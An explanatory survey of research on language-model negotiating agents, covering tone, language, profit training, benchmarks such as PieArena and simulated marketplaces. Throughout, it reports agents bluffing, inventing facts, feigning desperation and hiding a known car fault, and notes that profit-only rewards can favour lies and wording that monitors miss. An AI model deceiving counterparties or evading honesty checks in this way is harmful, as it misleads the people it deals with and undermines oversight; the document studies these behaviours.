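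Even that benefit depends on how much each side needs the deal. Jared Curhan, who led the competition with Vaccaro, told Walsh for *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives, because that side may put up with a rude counterpart. A supplier that depends on one large retailer might be an example. If the principal's own alternatives are so good that it would lose almost nothing from an impasse, a friendlier agent that closes more deals on worse terms may not be worth having.

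### Pretending to be desperate

An older experiment suggests that emotional language can also change the price. In 2024, Bianchi and colleagues gave some agents a personality and had them play bargaining games on their NegotiationArena platform. Agents that pretended to be desperate earned about 20% more against an ordinary GPT-4. In the running example, a 20% larger gain would lower a buyer's price from $80 to $76.

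One desperate buyer wrote that it was "in such a bind" and that "my funds are so limited", then asked the seller to come down to 45. A shrewd seller would hold out for more from a buyer who urgently needs the item and can't easily walk away, but would consider coming down for one who is short of money and may have a low maximum. Either GPT-4 responded to the buyer's lack of money and overlooked the urgency, or it gave way out of something like sympathy.

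The experiment is better evidence of cause than the MIT competition because the researchers assigned the personalities themselves. But the personalities changed the agents' offers as well as their wording, so either could have affected the result. In its private reasoning, the desperate buyer planned to make a low first offer that would not offend the seller. A "cunning" buyer insulted the seller's goods and opened at 10 in the same message. In another game, a cunning player mocked an offer of $50 out of $100, demanded $60 and got it.

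Bianchi and colleagues also report that aggressive agents won more often. Their measure of winning excludes ties, including games where the agents failed to agree and both got nothing. An aggressive agent could therefore improve its win rate while losing deals, much as "The Art of the Deal" lost them in the MIT competition.

All these results are now mainly of historical interest. The experiment used a November 2023 version of GPT-4, and current models may not give way to the same plea. Principals also have to decide whether they want an agent to invent a hardship on their behalf.

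### Changing the language

*The Language of Bargaining* tests whether the language agents negotiate in affects the result. Pairs of models bargained in English, Hindi, Punjabi and Gujarati, with the same rules and payoffs. The four models were GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Haiku, all now old. Every model faced each of the other three in both roles, and each pairing played each of three games 30 times per language, for 4,320 games in total.

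The first game was a version of the ultimatum game, with 100 units to divide.

| | English | Hindi | Punjabi | Gujarati |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate | 93.1% | 88.3% | 86.7% | 84.4% |
| Average first offer (out of 100) | 43.3 | 45.1 | 38.0 | 43.2 |

The lower acceptance rates in Punjabi and Gujarati are statistically significant, but the lower rate in Hindi is not. First offers were also significantly lower in Punjabi than in the other three languages. This might explain why Punjabi players refused more often, but not why Gujarati players did, since first offers in Gujarati were almost the same as in English. Games took longer in all three Indian languages than in English.

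The second game was a sale in which the item cost the seller 40 and was worth 60 to the buyer. Nearly every negotiation ended in a deal, whatever the language. Sellers got 36% of the surplus in English and between 40% and 41% in the other languages, which would be a difference of about $2 in the running example. None of these differences is statistically significant.

Language may still affect price. Results varied a lot from game to game, and a rough calculation from the published averages suggests the difference between Hindi and English could be anywhere from 3 points of the surplus in favour of buyers to 14 points in favour of sellers. A 14-point difference would be worth almost $6 in the running example.

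In the third game, players swapped two kinds of resource, and each could have the goal of holding as many units as possible. They traded about 16 units in English and almost 19 in the other languages. Swapping units doesn't create new ones, and the two players' holdings added up to 60 in every language, so the extra trade created no value by the study's own measure. The researchers interpret it as richer exploration in a cooperative game.

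The researchers wrote most of their instructions in English and, except in the English games, added a line telling each agent to speak and bargain only in the chosen language. The English games therefore differed from the others in more than language. To check whether this mattered, the researchers reworded the line in two ways and also wrote it in the chosen language. The main differences in the ultimatum game remained. It would also have been useful to run the English games with a line telling agents to bargain only in English.

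The study doesn't explain why the results differ between languages. The models may have learned different bargaining norms from the text in each language, or they may be worse at Punjabi and Gujarati because they learned from less text in those languages. If the second explanation is right, the differences should be smaller with newer models. Both agents always used the same language, so the results don't show whether a principal's own agent would gain by switching to another one.

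### What kind of wording moves the price?

Numerical instructions have the best-supported effect on price, judging by the discount factors in Liang and Xu's main experiment and the opening offers in the anchoring experiments. A principal who wants a better price should probably start by specifying an opening offer and a target.

General instructions about attitude are less dependable. In Anthropic's Project Deal, telling agents to be aggressive had no clear effect on prices, although the estimate was imprecise. Describing the relationship may matter more. In a 2025 study by Liu and Ning, cited by Liang and Xu, the prompt's description of the roles and the relationship changed how language models divided the surplus in a supply chain. An agent can infer from such a description what kind of deal to aim for, so this too may work through the offers rather than the persuasiveness of the messages.

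The clearest advice for reaching agreement is to avoid wording that drives the other side away, especially when the counterpart can easily leave and an impasse would be damaging. The evidence comes mainly from one small model that is now more than two years old. A counterpart that cares only about its principal's gain should ignore insults, and newer models may come closer to doing so.

Researchers could settle much of this question by separating the words from the numbers. On one side, ordinary software would set every offer from a fixed schedule, and a language model would write only the accompanying message, in a warm, neutral, aggressive or desperate tone assigned at random. Because the schedule would be the same for every tone, any difference in how much the counterpart conceded, or how often it walked away, would be due to the wording.

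## Does training on sales text or for profit change how an agent bargains?

Training an agent for profit can greatly change how it bargains. In April 2026, researchers reported that a mid-sized open model trained on bargaining profit got much lower prices as a buyer than GPT-5.4, then one of OpenAI's best models. The evidence that training on sales text changes bargaining is much weaker. Training on winning sales pitches made two models slightly more likely to misdescribe products, but that experiment involved no bargaining.

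An agent's bargaining habits could come from four kinds of training. A language model first learns to predict a huge body of general text. Its developer then tunes it to give answers that people like. A company can then fine-tune the model by training it further on a narrower set of examples, such as pitches that sold well. The company can also use reinforcement learning, in which the model carries out many negotiations and training strengthens the behavior that scored well.

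### Did models learn to sell from what they read?

AgenticPay suggests that models may sell better because they have read more about selling. This is plausible but remains a conjecture. Shops publish product pages and advertisements in bulk, while most shoppers pay the posted price and leave no record of haggling. Testing the idea would mean training copies of one model on equal amounts of sellers' and buyers' text, then comparing them in mirrored roles.

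A seller advantage in a benchmark is weak evidence for this idea, because the rules of the negotiation can also produce one. In a training experiment, Bergemann and colleagues had Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, negotiate against GPT-4.1. It got 32.5% of the surplus as a seller and 22.4% as a buyer. After they trained it on dialogues in which a single model had played both sides, its share rose to 60.6% as a seller and 40.8% as a buyer. The gap doubled from about 10 points to 20, although the training text had not favoured sellers in any obvious way. The seller always posted the first price, and the gap may have grown because the trained model was more skilled at using that move.

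### Does training to be agreeable make a model a soft bargainer?

Bergemann and colleagues blame models' bargaining failures partly on training that rewards agreeableness, but they did not test this. The best evidence on the question comes from simple games in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (Lu, Dhanda and colleagues, 2025). In one, a version of the prisoner's dilemma, the second player sees whether the first cooperated or betrayed before choosing, and always earns more by betraying. When the first player had cooperated, a 2024 version of GPT-4o cooperated in return 98% of the time, compared with 31% for people in an earlier experiment. GPT-4o also proposed an even split in 96% of ultimatum games, while people did so in 51%.

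That looks like the result of training a model to be nice, but such training probably doesn't always make a model generous. OpenAI presumably tuned all three models to be helpful, yet o3-mini and o4-mini, released in early 2025, proposed an even split only 2% and 1% of the time and almost never cooperated in the other game. Both are reasoning models, and their extra training on mathematics and code may have changed how they play. To isolate the effect of agreeableness, researchers would need to test the same model before and after its developer tuned it to be helpful.

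### Training on pitches that won customers

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B to write sales pitches for electronics listed on Amazon. Each model wrote two pitches for each of 1,024 products. GPT-4o-mini simulated twenty customers with different personalities, who each chose the pitch they preferred. El and Zou then fine-tuned each model on the pitch most customers chose and the reasoning the model had written before it. In a second version, the models also learned to predict the customers' comments on both pitches.

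The trained models then competed with their original versions to sell another 1,024 products. GPT-4o compared each pitch with the product description and marked any misrepresentation. In the table, a win rate of 50% would mean that training had no effect on sales.

| | Win rate after training | Misleading pitches before | Misleading pitches after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, winning pitches only | 56.3% | 2.28% | 2.41% |
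| Llama, pitches and comments | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Qwen, winning pitches only | 50.1% | 0.91% | 1.43% |
| Qwen, pitches and comments | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |

The 6.3% increase in sales and the 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing reported together in the study's summary come from different versions of the training. When Llama learned only from winning pitches, it gained 6.3 points in sales and its misrepresentation rose by 5.7%. When it also learned from comments, misrepresentation rose by 14.0%, or about three more misleading pitches per thousand. GPT-4o checked the pitches three times and found exactly the same rate before and after training in two of the checks, so the whole 14.0% rise comes from the remaining check.

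Qwen's misrepresentation rose by much more in relative terms, but its sales barely rose. That doesn't fit the idea that a model gives up honesty for sales.

El and Zou got stronger evidence from a rerun that described the simulated customers by age, income and similar facts instead of by personality. After training on pitches and comments, Llama had a win rate of 57.1%, and the share of its pitches that were misleading rose from 2.44% to 3.58%, with an increase in all three checks. Average misrepresentation rose in all eight combinations of model, training version and type of customer, although several increases are too small to rely on individually.

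In one example, the original model's pitch for a watch case didn't mention the case's material. After training, the model praised its "soft and flexible silicone material", a detail that wasn't in the product description. The models had instructions to stay truthful, but the customers judged the pitches without checking them against the description, so an invented detail could win sales without penalty.

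The sales gain also appeared with human participants. El and Zou showed them pairs of descriptions, and the participants preferred the trained Llama's in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%).

The customers chose between two pitches and never made an offer, so the experiment can't show whether a model trained on sales text would bargain better, such as by getting $90 instead of $85 for the item in the running example. It also can't show an advantage for sellers over buyers, because a winning pitch took the sale from another seller.

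The experiment is more relevant to what an agent might say while bargaining. A buyer's agent reading a listing is in much the same position as the simulated customers, and El and Zou argue that training against simulated buyers will match real use even more closely once agents do the buying. Unlike those customers, a negotiating agent can ask what the case is made of and refuse to pay until it gets an answer it can check.

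### Training on the choices of a self-interested player

A company could also train an agent on worked examples of profitable decisions. Lu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 400 such examples, all from the prisoner's dilemma described above. They trained a second copy on the choices of a moral agent, which also asks what would happen if everyone acted as it does. Both sets of examples come from one formula:

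value of a choice = (1 − k) × (expected payoff) + k × (payoff if the other player made the same choices).

The self-interested agent has k = 0 and the moral agent has k = 0.5. In one example, both players get 81 points if they cooperate and 38 if they betray each other. If only one betrays, the betrayer gets 90 and the other player gets 34. The self-interested agent expects 28% of others to return its cooperation, so its expected score from cooperating first is 0.28 × 81 + 0.72 × 34 = 47.2 points. It expects 11% to cooperate after it betrays, so its expected score from betraying first is 0.11 × 90 + 0.89 × 38 = 43.7. It should therefore cooperate when it moves first. When it moves second, it should betray, because betraying a player who has cooperated earns 90 points instead of 81.

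The training worked well when the agents moved second. After a cooperative first move, the self-interested agent never cooperated, while the moral agent cooperated 89% of the time. The original GPT-4o, when only told to be self-interested, still cooperated every time.

The bargaining results were different. In the study's ultimatum game, the proposer offers either an even split of 100 points or one particular uneven split. If the responder refuses, both players get 10 points. The table shows how often each model said it would accept the uneven split.

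| Points offered to the responder | 40 | 35 | 30 | 25 | 20 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o before training | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 96% | 54% |
| Trained to be self-interested | 100% | 100% | 96% | 24% | 14% | 0% |
| Trained to be moral | 67% | 72% | 66% | 60% | 26% | 2% |
| o3-mini and o4-mini, no extra training | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A player who cares only about its own points should accept every one of these offers, since even the lowest, 15 points, is more than the 10 it gets for refusing. But the agent trained on self-interested choices became more willing to refuse than the original model. Each time it refused an offer of 25, it gave up 15 points.

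As a proposer, it always offered the even split. That made sense given its prediction that responders would refuse an uneven split at least half the time, but people in the earlier experiment accepted between 81% and 96% of such offers. An 80–20 split, which 88% of them accepted, would have earned the proposer about 72 points on average instead of 50.

Training on one game therefore taught the agent the right choices for part of that game but didn't make it a good bargainer. The training examples contained no offers to accept or refuse, so training on actual negotiations might still work.

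Self-interested training doesn't necessarily lead to higher prices either. Lu and colleagues also had pairs of agents set prices as competing sellers. When the instructions stressed long-run profit, the original GPT-4o charged the most, close to a monopolist's price, and the self-interested agent charged less. The study ran each setting only three times, and the sellers set prices without haggling with anyone.

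### Learning from good negotiations, then from a score

Bergemann and colleagues trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, on actual bargaining in two stages. They first had DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, negotiate with itself, and filtered the resulting dialogues. The small models learned to reproduce each turn from the conversation so far. In the second stage, which used reinforcement learning, they bargained with GPT-4.1 as either buyer or seller and received a score for each negotiation:

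R = 0.5 × format + 0.5 × execution + 0.5 × consistency + surplus share.

Format is the fraction of the agent's messages that contain a valid command, and execution is the fraction of those commands that run. Consistency falls when the agent accepts a worse deal than one it has already refused or makes a similar mistake with its own proposals. Each part ranges from 0 to 1.

In the $85 sale from the running example, a seller that makes no technical mistakes scores 1.5 for the first three parts and 0.625 for its surplus share, or 2.125 in total. It scores 1.5 if the negotiation fails, and also if it sells for $55, which is $5 below its cost, because a loss-making deal counts as a surplus share of zero.

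The training algorithm runs each negotiation eight times and compares each attempt's score with the average for the group. If four attempts close at $85 and four fail, the average score is 1.81, so training makes whatever the agent did in the successful attempts more likely. But training can't make the agent prefer walking away to selling at a loss, because both get the same score.

The first stage roughly doubled the models' surplus shares. When the 8B model bought from GPT-4.1, its share rose from 22.4% to 40.8%, which would lower the price in the running example from about $91 to $84. Against o3-mini, its share rose from 11.2% to 36.1%. In the lowest price tier, where weak buyers usually do worst, its share against o3-mini rose from 1.8% to 31.5%.

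The larger model got better terms but closed fewer deals. When it was the seller against GPT-4.1, its agreement rate fell from 97.3% to 49.3%. Reinforcement learning raised the rate to 99.0%, but the model's share fell back to about where it had started. Bergemann and colleagues conclude that the first stage taught the models to hold out for good terms and the second taught them to close deals.

With each impasse counted as zero, the 14B seller averaged about 38% of the surplus against GPT-4.1 before training and 40% after both stages. After the first stage alone, it averaged at most about 34%, because half its negotiations failed and its share was no more than 68% in any price tier. The first stage therefore improved this seller's terms in the deals it closed but lowered its average share overall. For the 8B buyer, the first stage improved the terms and also raised the agreement rate from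 53.5% to 69.8%, so its average share rose from 12% to 28%.

The lack of a penalty for bad deals probably made the 8B seller more likely to accept them. When no worthwhile deal with o3-mini was possible, the 8B seller sold at a loss in 4.0% of its negotiations before training, 0.25% after the first stage and 6.5% after reinforcement learning. The 14B seller almost never did so at any stage. The study tested only two model sizes and used one counterpart during reinforcement learning, so it can't show whether larger models are generally less prone to this problem.

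### Rewarding a buyer for profit alone

The most successful training so far used only reinforcement learning. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a buyer built on a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. They are a different team from the one behind AgenticPay. "Verifiable" means that software can calculate the score from the price and the two sides' limits, so nobody has to judge the conversation. If there is a deal, the buyer's reward is

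R = (budget − price)/|budget − cost|.

An impasse earns 0. If the buyer offers more than its budget or breaks the required format, the negotiation ends with a reward of −1. In the running example, the buyer earns (100 − 85)/40 = 0.375 for a price of $85, 0.75 for a price of $70, and −1 for offering $105. Under Bergemann and colleagues' scoring, a buyer that paid $105 would score no worse than one that walked away.

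The seller was another copy of the same Qwen3 model, and software stopped it from selling below cost. The buyer and seller bargained over 802 Amazon products. At first the buyer opened close to its budget. During the first 12 rounds of training, it learned to open much lower and got better prices. Between rounds 12 and 20 it opened too low, and many negotiations ended in deadlock. It then raised its opening offers slightly, and more deals closed. After round 30 it began opening lower again, but about 90% of negotiations still ended in a deal, and the conversations became longer.

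One test product had a list price of $70, and the buyer's budget was $56. Before training, the buyer opened at $50, and when the seller asked for $60, it immediately offered its full $56. After training, it offered $10, then $25, then $30, which the seller accepted.

The table shows how three buyers did on 128 products that were not used in training. The trained buyer had never met GPT-5.4 before.

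| Buyer | Share against Qwen3 seller | Agreement rate | Share against GPT-5.4 seller | Agreement rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, trained | 83.9% | 92.0% | 40.8% | 75.0% |
| Qwen3, untrained | 23.9% | 73.4% | 3.9% | 60.5% |
| GPT-5.4 with high reasoning | 43.8% | 91.8% | 18.2% | 91.4% |

In the running example, the trained buyer would pay the Qwen3 seller about $66, and GPT-5.4 would pay about $82. Against the GPT-5.4 seller, the trained buyer would pay $84 and GPT-5.4 would pay $93. Training for profit therefore helped less against an unfamiliar and more capable seller, and the trained buyer lost a quarter of its deals.

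The study's figures for the GPT-5.4 seller are not entirely consistent. Liu and colleagues report average rewards of 0.408 for the trained buyer and 0.182 for GPT-5.4, the same as their shares. If the shares cover only completed deals and an impasse earns zero, the averages should be nearer 0.31 and 0.17, which still puts the trained buyer well ahead.

The comparison also favours the trained buyer because it had practised on hundreds of products from the same dataset and GPT-5.4 had not. The trained buyer may have learned how far below the list price these sellers' costs usually were. A test on goods with a different relationship between list price and cost would show how much of the skill carries over.

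The trained buyer also did best against sellers instructed to beg, insult the buyer or refuse almost everything. It averaged 0.499 against the insulting seller, for example, while GPT-5.4 averaged 0.126. Begging reduced GPT-5.4's earnings only slightly, from 0.402 against an ordinary seller to 0.380, and reduced the trained buyer's more, from 0.766 to 0.695. These results don't support Liu and colleagues' view that general-purpose models do poorly against the begging seller because of "artificial empathy".

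Liu and colleagues also credit the later gains to increasingly sophisticated persuasion. But the buyer's offers changed along with its words, so it may also have learned better when to concede and by how much. The experiment did not separate the effect of the persuasion from that of the offers.

It is unclear why reinforcement learning improved both terms and agreement in Liu and colleagues' study but mostly improved agreement in Bergemann and colleagues' study. Both rewards give the agent no profit when it walks away, so that feature can't fully explain the lower shares in Bergemann and colleagues' study. The two studies used different models and counterparts, and Liu and colleagues trained only one role.

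Neither study had two profit-trained agents bargain with each other. If both had learned to open at extreme prices and wait, they might get stuck, as this buyer did between rounds 12 and 20. If they trained together, they might instead learn to compromise.

### Must a profit reward produce deception?

The buyer's reward in Liu and colleagues' study depends on the price and the limits, so a true statement and a false one earn the same reward if they lead to the same deal. In the $56 example, the trained buyer told the seller at $30, "I can go no higher," when it could have gone $26 higher. This one transcript doesn't show that training made the model lie more often, because the researchers didn't count false statements before and after training.

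If the reward ignores truthfulness, training encourages a lie only when lying raises the agent's average reward. Suppose the buyer in the running example can get a price of $85 honestly, or $75 by claiming that $75 is its limit. The claim raises its gain from $15 to $25. But the seller may believe the claim and leave, and then the buyer gains nothing. Lying raises the buyer's average gain only if the seller leaves less than 40% of the time. A buyer that deals with the same seller repeatedly also risks losing its credibility, and training on one-off negotiations leaves out that risk.

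Training that rewards success but ignores truth can make a model either more or less accurate. El and Zou also trained models to appeal to simulated readers with social media posts about news stories. When the training included comments, Llama's win rate rose to 52.4% while the share of its posts containing disinformation fell from 7.8% to 5.5%. Qwen's disinformation rose in the same task, from 1.7% to 4.8%.

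An agent can also bargain hard without saying anything false. A buyer's agent can open with an offer of $10 without claiming anything about the buyer's budget, and any agent can decline to reveal its limit.

None of these studies trained a negotiator with honesty as part of its reward, so we can only guess at the effect. El and Zou suggest using automated checks during training to detect and discourage bad behaviour, but they warn that no single check can catch every kind. The closest evidence comes from Liu and colleagues' study, which penalised offers that exceeded the budget. These offers fell from 10.35% before training to 0.10% after, which suggests that a model can learn a rule quickly when software can reliably detect violations.

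Some lies would be almost as easy to detect in a simulation. The software stores the buyer's real maximum and whether the buyer has another offer, so it can detect a false claim about either, such as a stated limit of $75. Claims about a product's quality are harder, because checking them means comparing free text with the facts. GPT-4o's judgements about misleading pitches matched human judgements in 18 of the 20 cases that El and Zou checked.

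The penalty would have to be larger if the check caught fewer false claims. In the example, the false limit raises the buyer's reward from 0.375 to 0.625, a gain of 0.25, if the seller always stays. With a penalty of 0.5 and a check that catches 80% of such claims, the expected penalty is 0.4, which is more than the gain. If the check catches only 40%, the expected penalty is 0.2, and lying still raises the buyer's expected reward. Training would then also favour wording that the check tends to miss, such as "I'd struggle to justify more than $75."

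In this example, honesty costs the principal $10, so a company that trains its own agent has little reason to add the penalty unless lying would hurt it in some other way. Model providers could require the penalty or refuse certain kinds of training. When El and Zou tried to fine-tune GPT-4o-mini on election material, OpenAI's system rejected the job. They report no comparable restriction on training a model to sell.

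## Do negotiating agents lie, and can they be manipulated?

Language-model agents often say false things when they bargain, though researchers' counts mix ordinary bluffs with invented facts. The evidence that lying gets an agent a better deal is weak. Other parties can also mislead the agents, and some models are much easier to mislead than others.

### Secrets, bluffs, puffery and false statements

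Negotiators and courts don't treat every misleading remark as a lie. In the running example, the seller's agent could leave the buyer with a wrong or incomplete picture in four ways:

- It keeps its limit secret. When the buyer asks for its lowest price, it declines to answer.
- It bluffs about its $60 limit by saying that it can't go below $90.
- It calls the item a fantastic buy. Lawyers call such vague praise puffery.
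- It states a false fact, for instance that another buyer has offered $88 or that the item has never needed a repair.

In American law, fraud generally requires a false statement of a material fact on which the other side reasonably relied. Puffery usually isn't fraud because it is opinion. A bluff about one's limit usually isn't either, because experienced negotiators expect such claims and discount them. The American Bar Association's ethics rules for lawyers make a similar allowance. Inventing a rival offer is riskier because the buyer may reasonably rely on it. Silence is usually lawful, but some places require sellers to disclose known serious defects, and a half-truth can count as a false statement.

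By these standards, the profit-trained buyer was bluffing when it falsely claimed it could go no higher than $30. Other cases are harder to classify. Miceli-Barone and colleagues used an AI judge with full information to assess the honesty of their grocery traders. They give the example of a seller that offered $1.95 as a "fair price" when its minimum was $1.29. They call this misleading because the markup is 51%, but a court would probably treat "fair" as an opinion.

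### Business-school cases for agents and students

The most detailed figures on lying come from *PieArena*, the Yale-led benchmark first published in February 2026. Its cases come from negotiation courses at an elite business school. In one, a homeowner and a contractor haggle over the price of a job after a tornado. In another, a recruiter and a candidate settle salary, location, start date and other terms. Each side knows only its own payoffs and fallback, and the two sides have up to six rounds to agree.

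The researchers started with 326 models and kept 13. To qualify, a model had to walk away from a property sale in which no acceptable deal existed, and complete a job negotiation without accepting a deal worse than its fallback. In the main tournament, every model negotiated against every other model six times in each role of each case. The tournament and the other experiments together produced more than 25,000 negotiations between agents.

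To rank the models, the researchers gave each one a skill score and chose the scores that best fit all the results at once. The expected share of the surplus for one side is

1/(1 + e^(−z)), where z = own skill − counterpart's skill + first-speaker effect + role effect.

If two models are equally skilled and neither has another advantage, z is 0 and each model's expected share is 50%. A skill gap of 0.4 raises the better model's expected share to about 60%, and a favourable role worth another 0.2 raises it to about 65%. Unlike a simple count of wins, this method distinguishes a 51% share from a 90% share. The order of the games doesn't affect the scores, whereas it does in the Elo system used for chess. However, each model gets one score for both roles, and other tournaments suggest that buying and selling are partly separate skills.

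Without scaffolding, GPT-5 got the largest average share, 58.2%, followed by xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast with 55.3% and Gemini 3 Pro with 54.7%. Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 came last with 40.3%. Newer models have since replaced most of these models.

The benchmark also includes 167 sessions with students. In 23 of these, two students negotiated a job offer with each other and realised 87.4% of the possible surplus on average. In the same case, pairs of GPT-5 agents realised 96.0% and pairs of Claude Opus 4.5 agents realised 80.0%, both significantly different from the students' result. With scaffolding, no model did significantly worse than the students.

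In the other 144 sessions, a student faced GPT-5. GPT-5 got 60.3% of the surplus in a property sale where only the price was negotiable, but it was always the buyer, so its share may partly reflect an advantage of that role. In a job negotiation with several terms, students who had just been coached on such deals got 53.8%, not significantly more than GPT-5. Both figures cover only completed deals. The students were not seasoned negotiators. In the property sale, only one reported professional experience, and only a third of those who named their programme were taking an MBA.

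### How often did the agents lie?

An AI judge read each transcript alongside both sides' private instructions and listed the lies. It counted invented facts, false claims about the speaker's own private information, and false claims about the rules of the case. It didn't count opinions, vague phrases such as "budget is tight", or miscalculations of a deal's value.

The lie rate is the number of lies divided by the number of messages. Gemini 3 Pro's rate of 39.9% is about two lies in every five messages, or more than one in a typical negotiation. The table gives the rates without scaffolding for nine of the 13 models. For reputation, a second AI judge scores how suitable the agent seemed for repeat business, out of 100.

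| | Lie rate, all cases | Price only | Several terms | Average surplus share | Reputation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 39.9% | 24.0% | 47.9% | 54.7% | 63.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.9% | 35.4% | 33.2% | 50.2% | 64.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.7% | 50.4% | 23.3% | 49.6% | 61.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 26.8% | 36.2% | 23.4% | 54.2% | 63.2 |
| GPT-5 | 22.6% | 28.9% | 19.6% | 58.2% | 64.1 |
| o4-mini | 19.7% | 46.8% | 6.4% | 41.4% | 57.5 |
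| Grok 3 | 16.1% | 35.4% | 7.9% | 49.7% | 59.1 |
| Grok 4 | 11.3% | 20.6% | 6.7% | 52.1% | 61.2 |
| Grok 3 Mini | 5.8% | 11.7% | 3.1% | 44.9% | 56.4 |

xAI's Grok models had low rates overall, but mainly because they rarely lied in the cases with several terms. When only the price was at stake, Grok 3 lied more often than Gemini 3 Pro. Most models lied more in that case, perhaps because a negotiator with nothing else to trade has to argue from costs, urgency and other offers, which the counterpart can't check.

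These rates include plenty of ordinary bluffing, which human negotiators also do all the time. In the tornado case, o4-mini, as the homeowner, called an offer of about $9,500 its true maximum when its limit was $17,000. Claude Sonnet 4.5, as the contractor, called $8,875 its "absolute bottom line" when it could have gone down to $7,000. But the contractor also made up a claim that the tornado had raised the cost of renting equipment. In a job negotiation, Gemini 3 Pro refused a term by falsely saying that the company's lawyers had banned it. Because the rates count bluffs and invented facts together, a principal can't tell from them how often an agent makes the kind of statement that could lead to a lawsuit.

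Some of the listed lies may be mistakes. Grok 4, as a job candidate, claimed that a salary of $144,000 was $21,000 below the middle of the market range, but the middle given in its instructions was about $150,000. It may have made up the larger gap or muddled the numbers. The judge also had to treat any concrete fact missing from the instructions as false, and an agent playing a contractor from a one-page brief will sometimes improvise details that a real contractor's agent could take from real invoices.

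The judge's labels are only moderately reliable. Its lie counts had a correlation of 0.755 with human labels on 96 transcripts, but eight AI judges agreed with each other only weakly (0.33, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The difference between Grok 4 and Gemini 3 Pro is probably real, but the two-point difference between GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 could easily be noise.

### Did lying pay?

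Lying seems to have helped a little. In 3,270 completed deals with several terms, the side that lied more tended to get a larger share, even after the researchers controlled for which models were playing. One extra lie per message, which is a huge difference in lying, was associated with only 3.23 more percentage points of the surplus. Moving from Grok 4's lie rate to Gemini 3 Pro's higher one would correspond to a gain of less than one point, or about 37 cents of the $40 surplus in the running example.

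Even this may overstate the benefit of lying. The analysis leaves out failed negotiations, so it misses any lie that drove the other side away. Lying also wasn't randomly assigned, so some of the apparent benefit may come from harder bargaining by agents that also bluff more. But the analysis could instead understate the benefit, because it leaves out the price-only case, where lying was more common and might be worth more.

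Scaffolding changed both how often the agents lied and how well they did. In the price-only case, it cut GPT-5's lie rate from 28.9% to 12.9%, but GPT-5's share fell only from 63.1% to 60.3%, so it evidently didn't need to lie often to win. GPT-4.1's lie rate rose from 37.6% to 62.1%, and its share fell from 52.0% to 46.4%. The scaffolding also changed how the agents planned, so lying may not explain either result.

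Lying didn't obviously hurt an agent's reputation. Across the 13 models, those that lied more had better reputations on average, with a correlation of about 0.69. Grok 3 Mini lied least and had the lowest reputation score. This is probably because the reputation judge saw the conversation but not the private instructions, which a counterpart's agent can't see either. An invented company policy looks like a real one, and a fluent agent that explains its refusals seems more professional than a blunt one.

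### Hidden faults and competing bids

Business simulations put more pressure on agents by giving them something to hide. In *Thinking Out Loud* (2026), seller agents knew about a transmission fault that would lower the price. Every seller model withheld this information when revealing it threatened the sale. An automated monitor flagged between 83 and 179 deceptive events in the 100 negotiations run for each combination of models, and the number did not rise consistently with model size.

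The pair with the fewest deception events, two copies of a large Qwen model, had 83. This count alone doesn't establish the study's conclusion that even the most honest agents are highly likely to deceive at least once in a negotiation, because several events can occur in one negotiation. The seller's silence about the broken transmission is more worrying than the count, since a buyer who unknowingly buys a car with that fault loses far more than one who believes a bluff about the seller's minimum price.

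Unmonitored sellers got higher prices than monitored ones. This fits the idea that hiding a fault raises the price more when the fault is serious, though a monitor could also lower prices by making the buyer more cautious.

Agents also deceive when they compete with rivals for the same customer. In *Evolving Deception* (2026), agents submitted competing bids, a setup closer to a sales contest than to two-sided bargaining. In single-round bidding, the agents deceived in more than 84% of cases by default. When the instructions explicitly allowed deception, GPT-5's bids contained more of it (its deception density score rose from 0.64 to 0.78), but it didn't win more often. The study also reports that deception increased as agents adapted over repeated rounds, much as training on winning pitches increased misrepresentation in El and Zou's experiment.

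### Microsoft's simulated marketplace

An agent can also do badly by believing too much or choosing too quickly. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a simulated market at Microsoft to study both problems. In its larger version, agents for 100 customers look for a restaurant or a contractor among 300 businesses, each with its own agent. A customer's agent searches for businesses and messages them to ask about prices and amenities. The business agents reply with proposals, and the customer's agent pays for the one it wants.

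An order either meets all of a customer's needs or is worthless:

customer's gain = value × fit − price.

Fit is 1 if the order includes every item and amenity the customer asked for, and 0 otherwise. The value is twice the average price of the items. If a meal costs $12 on average, a customer who gets everything for $11 gains $13. A customer who pays $11 at a restaurant without the parking they needed loses $11.

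When the software gave the agents the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible total gain for customers. As the number of search results rose from three to 100 in the restaurant market, customers' total gain fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so it could probably do better. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many they could see.

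Every model strongly favoured the first proposal it received, choosing it in 60% to 100% of cases. In some tests, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never chose a later one. Bansal and colleagues report that replying first gave a 10- to 30-fold advantage, but it was sometimes smaller. In the contractor market, GPT-4.1 chose the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13.3% of the time, a ratio of 4.5.

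Accepting the first proposal does harm only if another would have been better. In a companion test of whether the order of search results mattered, the three businesses were identical, so the agents lost nothing by accepting at once if the proposals were identical too. In a real market, a buyer's agent that accepts the first price below its $100 maximum might pay $95 when a slower seller would have asked for $75. Sellers would then have more reason to reply fast than to charge less.

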